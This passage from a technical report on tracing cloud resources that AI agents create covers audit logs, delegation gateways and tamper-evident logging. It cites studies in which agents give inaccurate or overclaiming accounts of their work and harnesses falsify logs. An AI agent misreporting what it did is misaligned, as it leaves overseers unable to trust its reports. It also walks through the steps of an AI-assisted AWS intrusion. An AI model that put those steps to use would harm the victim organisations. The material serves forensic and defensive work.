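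An AI agent is harder to divide into independent passes through its loop, because everything earlier in its conversation can influence its next action. If A2 reads ten files and then creates Q, the records may show that A2 created Q without showing which file, if any, led it to do so. Computing the list of resources doesn't require that detail, but an investigator who suspects that someone planted instructions in one of the files needs it.

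Anomaly ranking keeps all the edges in the graph and lists the most unusual parts first. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes two such systems for detecting attacks. ProvDetector selects suspicious paths and looks for outliers among them, and Kairos uses a neural network to give each event an anomaly score. Ranking is much less useful for an agent that is doing its job, because F, RF and T look just like the results of any other deployment. An operator who removed only the unusual resources would probably leave all three running.

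Newer tools give the investigator more control over the search. *ProGQL* attributes dependency explosion to methods that identify dependencies mainly by the order of events, a weakness that time windows share. It argues that experts need to choose the filters and weights for each case, and that investigators often have to combine results from several searches.

*SherAgent* uses a language model to work backwards through the logs, repeatedly querying them and filtering the results. It reports that existing systems keep many irrelevant nodes even when they reconstruct the complete attack chain, so dependency explosion was still a problem in July 2026. It also finds that a language model given the task without enough knowledge of how to investigate misses real attacks and raises false alarms.

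Partitioning seems the best of these approaches for tracing an agent's resources, because cloud platforms already issue most of the identifiers it requires. Role sessions, run IDs and request IDs all divide a shared identity's work into small units. The company mainly has to keep those identifiers and use them as nodes.

### Two intrusions across many identities

Attackers who use AI agents also leave chains that pass through many identities. Elastic's *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* uses CloudTrail logs to reconstruct one such intrusion, which spanned eight AWS identities in four accounts over 16 days. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source tool whose AI agents look for weaknesses in computer systems. According to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), the Chinese security company ThreatBook bought the tool in September 2026 and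 withdrew the open-source version in November because of such abuse, but independent copies are still available.

The burst in Elastic's title averages one call every 2.5 milliseconds. Matching those calls to another log by time would be difficult, because a clock error of one second is about seven times as long as the whole burst. Temporary credentials often last only an hour, so an intruder active for the full 16 days needs either permanent keys or a series of temporary ones. The investigator therefore can't count on following a single key ID from beginning to end.

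According to a description quoted by The Hacker News, CyberStrikeAI keeps planning, execution and evidence in "one auditable workspace". That workspace would be the best starting point for a forward search, but the attacker has it, so the victim has to work backwards from the cloud logs.

In such a case, how the intruder moved between identities determines which fields can connect them. If the intruder took on roles, key IDs connect the sessions, and `sharedEventID` connects the two accounts' records of the same request. If the intruder created or stole a permanent key, there may be no role request to find.

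*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack that used both methods. Brucato and Clark's team at the security company Sysdig observed the attack in November 2025 and found several signs that the attacker was using language models. The attacker began with a user's key from a public storage bucket. That user could change the code of Lambda functions, so the attacker replaced the code of an existing function, `EC2-init`, which ran under an administrator's role. The new code created an access key for an administrator named `frick` and returned it to the attacker.

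An investigator could follow that part of the attack with these links:

| Hop | Evidence for the link |
| --- | --- |
| Stolen key to the changed function | Key ID in the entry for the code update |
| Changed function to its run | Function name in the role session |
| Run to `frick`'s new key | Key ID in the response to the creation request |
| New key to what the attacker did with it | The same key ID in later entries |

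A search that followed only role requests would have missed this route, because the attacker changed code that already ran under the function's role and never requested it. The connection is a definition link, like the one between the agent's code and F.

The attacker also took on six roles in 14 sessions, sometimes using one role to reach another. Brucato and Clark count the 14 sessions and five users as 19 separate principals. The graph must also keep the sessions separate, because the victim's own staff may have been using some of the same roles at the time.

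Investigators who follow AWS's guide to CloudTrail investigations connect events using network addresses, session names and other details, but the addresses were unreliable here because the attacker used a tool that changed them for each request. The session names, which included `explore`, `pwned` and `claude-session`, were more helpful because they appear to show what the attacker was trying to do at each stage. Ordinary session names would not have revealed this.

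The case also shows why the inventory can't replace the forward search. The attacker launched a powerful server that cost $32.77 an hour and shut it down after five minutes. An inventory taken the next day would have missed the server, which would still matter to someone explaining the bill or working out what the attacker had done.

The opposite mistake is to list things that never existed. The attacker left a Terraform file in one of the victim's buckets that declared a function for generating new credentials, but lost access before deploying it. The list of what the attacker created should include the file but not the function, because no creation entry exists for the function. Someone should delete the file before anyone runs it.

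## How much can the logs prove?

The search from session S1 finds all seven items because every record in the example exists and is accurate. Real logs have gaps, and some fields contain whatever value a program supplied. An investigator therefore also has to judge what a chain of join keys proves and what it means when the chain stops.

### One log, several possible histories

In June 2026, Mishra and Sharad proved that ordinary logs and traces can't always show which delegation an action belongs to. They define a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a person or service to an agent, such as Dana giving the agent its task. An agent may work under several delegations at once, perhaps for different people.

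Their proposition covers data that consists of events, the causal links between them (such as the parent links in a distributed trace), and each event's attributes, such as the actor, action, resource and time. If no attribute encodes the delegation, at least two different assignments of events to delegations fit the same data, so nobody can work out the true assignment from that data alone.

They give an example with six events. One agent is working under two delegations, d1 and d2, during the same period, and its actions appear in two traces:

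| Event | Action | Trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e1 | Read a file in Google Drive | A |
| e2 | Read messages in Slack | B |
| e3 | Read another file in Google Drive | A |
| e4 | Read a page in Confluence | B |
| e5 | Post a message in Slack | B |
| e6 | Write a file in Google Drive | A |

Mishra and Sharad offer two assignments that fit this data. One gives d1 every event in trace A, and the other gives d1 every event in Google Drive. But the example is mistaken, because the three Drive events are the same three events that make up trace A, so the two assignments are identical.

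To repair it, suppose instead that d1 covers the four reads, and d2 covers the Slack post and the Drive write. This differs from the assignment by trace, and nothing in the table rules it out. The table fits all 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways to divide six events between two delegations so that each has at least one event.

The general proof doesn't rely on the example. It treats logging as a function that takes the full history and returns only what the logs contain:

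```
log(events, causal links, attributes, assignment)
    = (events, causal links, attributes)
```

The function takes the assignment as input but returns the same result for every assignment of the same events, so no method that reads only the result can tell the assignments apart.

### When a field does record the delegation

If no attribute encodes the delegation, the conclusion follows almost immediately. How much it matters depends on how often such an attribute is missing.

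In the Kubernetes cluster that Kubo described, several agent tasks shared one service account, so the logs couldn't distinguish between them. S1 can be identified because GitHub records `agent_session_id` for the agent's activity. In Steele's demonstration, the CloudTrail entry contains both the user and the agent's session. Several records together can also provide information that no single record contains. For example, F's creation entry doesn't mention S1, but its key ID leads to run 5512, then to m1 and S1.

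Mishra and Sharad argue that a session identifier isn't enough. One delegation can involve several sessions, because agents retry and child agents have their own sessions, and a plain identifier doesn't show which session started which. Richards and colleagues' GitHub data supports the point about multiple sessions. But some software does record which session started which. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examined the files that the agent software OpenClaw leaves behind. OpenClaw's session file can record a child session's parent in a field called `spawnedBy`, and the parent's log contains the call that started the child, including the child's session ID and task.

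Such a field removes the ambiguity in principle, but the investigator still has to check whether every event has it, whether it is correct, and who wrote it. Partial coverage can leave many assignments that fit. With two delegations, each event that lacks the field doubles the number of possible assignments, so 20 such events allow about a million.

The proposition also covers only authority, which Mishra and Sharad stress is separate from causation. One delegation can cover actions with no causal connection, and causally connected actions can fall under different delegations. If S1 had been handling requests from two people, the investigator might be unable to tell which of them F was for. The commit history would still show that the code from S1 declares F, which is all that someone who wants to remove F needs to know.

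### A gateway that records the delegation

Mishra and Sharad's remedy is to record the delegation at the moment the agent acts. They place a gateway, which is software that every call from the agent to a tool passes through, between the agent and its tools. For each call, the gateway does the following:

1. It intercepts the call and notes the tool, the operation and the resource.
2. It attaches a `delegation_id`, which it has issued to an authenticated person or service. If one delegation came from another, as when an agent starts a child agent, it also attaches a `delegation_parent_id`.
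3. It translates the operation into a common vocabulary, such as read, write, share or invoke, so that one query works across all the tools.
4. It writes the event to a log. If it can't determine the delegation, it records this explicitly.

An investigator can then retrieve every event under a delegation and its descendants without comparing times or traces. The gateway doesn't need to read prompts or the contents of files.

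To measure how much worse other methods perform, Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents working with a million files. They ran three workflows 3,000 times each. In the first, an agent reads from several tools in parallel and combines the results. In the second, agents start other agents and pass on part of their authority. In the third, an agent retries failed steps and backtracks. Only 60% to 80% of events had a trace identifier.

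They compared the gateway with three methods that can't see the delegation:

- **Trace only** groups events with the same trace ID. Where an event has none, it uses a session or task ID, or leaves the event on its own.
- **Time window** groups events that are close together. Mishra and Sharad tried windows of 5 seconds, 30 seconds and 2 minutes and reported the best for each workflow.
- **Hybrid** starts with groups by trace or session, then merges them using the time window, user, agent instance and tool. They consider it close to current practice in security teams.

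Ambiguity here is the number of different groupings that fit the data, so 1 is ideal. Recall is the share of a delegation's events that a method puts in the right group. The table gives medians, with the 5th percentile of recall in brackets.

| Workflow | Measure | Trace only | Time window | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel reads | Ambiguity | 1 | 169 | 1,543 |
| Parallel reads | Recall | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) |
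| Agents starting agents | Ambiguity | 1 | 10,856 | 107,718 |
| Agents starting agents | Recall | 1 (0.50) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Retries | Ambiguity | 1 | 130 | 1,107 |
| Retries | Recall | 0.04 (0.03) | 1 (0.68) | 1 (1) |

The gateway scores 1 on both measures for every event that passes through it, but Mishra and Sharad say this is true by construction. They also took the true assignments from the gateway's own records, so the gateway's assignments were almost certain to match. The score excludes events that bypass the gateway, and the simulation sent only about 80% of calls through it.

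The paper's text attributes the 10,856 to the trace-only method and the 0.79 to the hybrid, but its table lists both under the time window. As the paper defines ambiguity, it should depend on the data and not on the method, so the experiment's count must cover something narrower. Mishra and Sharad also don't report precision. A method that put all the events in one group would have perfect recall, which may partly explain why the hybrid does so well.

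The clearest measured result is that traces match delegations poorly. A typical delegation was spread over 35 unconnected pieces of the causal graph in the parallel workflow and 55 in the one with retries. In the remaining workflow it formed a single piece, because the simulation happened to give each delegation one connected trace. Mishra and Sharad chose the settings to stress the methods, so these numbers aren't estimates of what an ordinary company would see.

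A smaller test used real tool calls, with 50 runs of each workflow and about 70,000 events, but it measured only overhead and not accuracy. The extra fields added 247 bytes per event, and the gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Queries took about as long to run as before but were simpler to write, with one to three steps instead of six to fourteen.

### What the gateway doesn't see

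A gateway around the agent in S1 would record one useful event, the push of b1. R1, T and F act later with their own credentials, and their calls don't pass through the agent's gateway. If A2 also has a gateway, that gateway will record the creation of Q, but the delegation will probably start with RF and have no parent. A search for S1's delegation would then find one of the seven items, the same as a search for the agent's name.

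This is consistent with the perfect recall, which counts only covered events. Mishra and Sharad's design also lets services that a company controls write the same kind of event themselves. R1 could read a delegation ID from m1's commit message and attach it to whatever it deploys. The company would then be carrying the ID through the pipeline, as it would a run ID or commit hash, and could lose it in the same places.

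### Who wrote the record?

Records differ in how much an investigator should trust them, and the most useful thing to know about a field is who chose its value. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent until it names the records that would settle it and who writes each one. Applied to the example, this gives a rough ranking, from weakest to strongest:

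| Who chose the value | Examples | How it could be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent, or code it wrote | The agent's final report; the parent that F passes to A2 | Mistake, omission or false statement |
| Another program, with the platform copying the value | Role session name; User-Agent text | The program supplied a false value |
| The platform that carried out the action | Time of F's creation; temporary key ID | The platform failed to write or keep the entry |
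| A separate party that signed it | Subject of GitHub's token for R1 | The signer was mistaken, or someone stole its key |

A single log entry can contain values from different sources. AWS wrote all of F's creation entry, but the workflow set the session name in it, `gha-5512-1`. Mishra and Sharad's gateway similarly distinguishes an agent's labels from what the gateway observed. If the two conflict, the observed value takes precedence, and the conflict may be worth recording.

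The last two rows are close, and their order depends on the purpose. AWS is in the best position to know when F was created. A signature matters more when the company has to convince an outsider, who can use it to check that nobody has changed the value since it was signed. A signature from the agent's own software doesn't move a record out of the first row.

### Agents' accounts compared with other records

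An agent's own report is a poor basis for a list of what it created, mostly because such reports are short. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared final reports with logged tool calls in 5,115 coding sessions from real developers. The typical session had 59 actions, and its report contained four claims. On average, the report referred to 9.4% of the actions.

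A summary should leave things out, and reading a file is rarely worth mentioning. But some reports also made claims that the log didn't support. One said the agent had pushed its changes, though the log contained no `git push`. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't give a reliable rate for such claims, because they used a language model to judge them, and its judgments agreed poorly with a human coder's and were too favorable to the agents.

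*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested this more directly by asking twelve models to review sets of files and checking the transcripts to see which files each agent had opened. Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response was misleading because it either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. Six of the models covered more files when required to use child agents, but most of their remaining incomplete reviews were also misleading. These rates may not apply to creating cloud resources, but an agent's statement that it created nothing else is still weak evidence.

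The agent's session log is better evidence than its report because the log comes from the harness, the software that runs the model and makes its tool calls, rather than from the model. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. In one test, the researchers made a harness falsify its own log in 28 runs by leaving out a reply or inventing a sentence. The harness also protected the log with a hash chain, which verified as intact every time.

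Dai and colleagues then added a second record that the harness couldn't write to. This record covered all traffic between the harness and the model, every process started and every file changed. Comparing the two records shows what the harness left out and what it added. With rules fixed before the runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. On an earlier set, it found 109 of 115 alterations but flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs until the researchers added exceptions. All the tasks lasted seven minutes or less.

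The comparison also found a fault that nobody had planted. In 19 of 28 runs, the SWE-agent harness rejected replies from the model, mostly because they contained several tool calls, and logged neither the replies nor the rejections. Those calls never ran, so they created no resources. But nothing in the logs would have led a reader to suspect a gap.

A company tracing resources already has a second record of many actions, because AWS and GitHub keep logs that the harness can't edit. If the session log shows that the agent created a bucket and AWS's CloudTrail log has no matching entry, the call may have failed or gone to another account. If CloudTrail has an entry and the session log doesn't, the harness may have dropped its own record of the call, or another program may have used the same credential.

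Other designs do the comparison automatically. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes a signed receipt for every tool call, so that software can detect a claimed call with no receipt and a receipt that the agent never mentions. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, intercept tool calls, shell commands and file changes, and compare them with the agent's own record to produce a score from 0 to 1. They mention an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when it had sent a request for Ashburn. They plan to measure how often this happens but haven't reported any measurements.

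### What a tamper-evident log adds

A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect later changes. *Auditable Agents* distinguishes four levels of protection: none, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained and signed. In a hash chain, each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the link to the next.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured what each layer of protection detects. They tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten different positions:

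| Protection | Edits and deletions found | Forks found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain log | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 90% | 0% |
| Hash chain, with a combined hash for each batch of 100 events | 100% | 0% |
| The same, with the combined hashes published on a blockchain | 100% | 100% |

The hash chain didn't detect changes to the final event, because no later entry contained that event's hash. In a fork, someone keeps two versions of the log and shows each to different people. Each version is internally consistent, so detecting a fork requires a copy of the hashes that the log's owner can't change.

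Logging takes little time, storage or money. Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, and publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 at the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed. *Auditable Agents* reports 8.3 milliseconds per call for a system that also checks each call against a policy before signing the record. Both delays are tiny compared with a language model's response time.

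But Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly don't aim for completeness. Their system protects the events it receives, and an event that never reaches it leaves no trace. Logs can lose events by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that when programs wrote to one audit file at the same time, 9.66% of records silently disappeared with two writers and 31.32% with eight. Several child agents sharing a log file could easily cause the same loss. Passing all events through a single writer, as the Flight Recorder does, avoids it.

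### Where records are missing

Most gaps in a cloud trail have ordinary causes. The example could have any of these:

| Cause | Example | What the investigator finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The platform doesn't log this event type by default | T calls F | No `Invoke` entry, although F ran |
| The retention period has ended | F's creation, 91 days later | Nothing in CloudTrail's event history |
| The agent used a shared token | The agent pushes b1 as a developer | An entry that names only the developer |
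| The chain entered another organisation | A vendor's agent uses a role in the company's account | The vendor's account number |

CloudTrail's event history covers 90 days. According to GitHub's guide to monitoring agents, *엔터프라이즈에서 에이전트 활동 모니터링*, the enterprise view of agent activity covers the last 180 days. If the company hasn't saved copies of these records, it loses F's creation entry after three months and GitHub's audit entries for S1 after six, while F still runs every day.

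The definition link lasts longer, because the Terraform state and the repository still lead from F to S1. They don't help trace B, because F created it and no infrastructure code declares it. Once B's creation entry has expired, the best remaining evidence may be that F's code creates buckets with similar names.

Shared accounts cause a different problem, because the records exist but have more than one possible explanation. Zhao gives an invented example of a company whose agent sends email. The agent's signed log verifies correctly and lists three external emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao doesn't attribute the fourth email to anyone until another record, such as the identity of the program that connected to the gateway, shows who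 sent it.

When work passes between organisations, each may have only part of the trace. *Auditable Agents* points out that people also copy agents' output into emails and tickets, which removes the record of where it came from. It reports one partial solution, in which each agent's model leaves a hidden statistical signal in its choice of words. In groups of four to six agents, this method attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, it attributed between 21.5% and 24.5% correctly, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. The signal has to be added as the text is generated. It identifies which agent wrote a text but not what the text caused, so it might show which agent wrote A2's instructions but not that A2 created Q.

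All of these gaps can occur when everyone is acting honestly, and someone who deliberately avoids the recorded routes can leave even less behind.

### Why an absent record proves little

The company's logs can't confirm that S1 led to the seven items and nothing else. F could also have created a database in an account whose logs the company doesn't collect, and the logs it does have would be identical whether or not that happened.

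Zhao proves a general version of this. If a violation could leave all the independent records unchanged, no sound rule can use those records to rule one out. Signatures or hash chains on the agent's own log don't help, because an action left out of the log doesn't change them.

The claim is much easier to disprove. An eighth resource with a sound chain of join keys back to S1 is enough, even if half the other logs are missing. Zhao therefore classes claims as supported, contradicted or undecidable. For an undecidable claim, the investigator should name the record that would have settled it. In another part of the email case, a company lost an hour of its authorisation server's log while moving data. The lack of a recorded approval for an email sent in that hour doesn't show that nobody approved it, though losing the log is itself a fault.

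A missing entry does count as evidence if the log is known to be complete for the period. *Auditable Agents* suggests marking the start and end of each phase of an agent's work, which would help distinguish a phase that didn't happen from one that nobody recorded. F could do this by ending every run with a line that gives the number of resources and child agents it created. Zeros would mean that F reported creating nothing. If the line were missing, the investigator would know that F had crashed or that its log was incomplete.

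### Using the inventory to limit the gap

The company can still put an upper limit on what it has missed, because the inventory includes existing resources even if nobody kept the logs of their creation. Zhao recommends comparing an agent's log with an independent record in both directions, and the inventory can serve as that record.

Suppose the company's AWS accounts contain 1,000 resources. The search traces five of them to S1: F, RF, T, B and Q. (This count excludes b1, which is in GitHub, and A2, which has finished running.) The backward search traces 940 others to people, other agents or older projects. The remaining 55 have no known origin, so between 5 and 60 of the existing AWS resources came from S1.

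Creation dates narrow the range further. If 40 of the 55 existed before S1 began, S1 can't have created them, and the range becomes 5 to 20. That leaves 15 resources, few enough for the investigator to examine by hand. Some may have a tag, a name that matches the code in m1, or an owner who recognises them.

The limit depends on the 940 links being correct. If the investigator traced some resources only by timing, they belong with the unexplained ones until there is better evidence. The inventory must also cover every account, Region and type of resource that the agent's code could have reached. The inventory doesn't show changes to existing resources, so an old bucket that F had made public would look the same as before unless the company also compared its settings.

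Mishra and Sharad suggest a similar check on tools. The company lists the tools an agent can use and looks for any with no events in the gateway's log. This check is weaker because the agent may not have needed the tool. A lack of events is stronger evidence if the company's network blocks every route except the gateway, because then the agent couldn't have used the tool unseen.

An inventory also misses anything that someone has since deleted, like the five-minute server in the attack Brucato and Clark described. Saving a copy of the inventory every day would limit this gap to resources that existed for less than a day, and saving one every hour, to those that existed for less than an hour.
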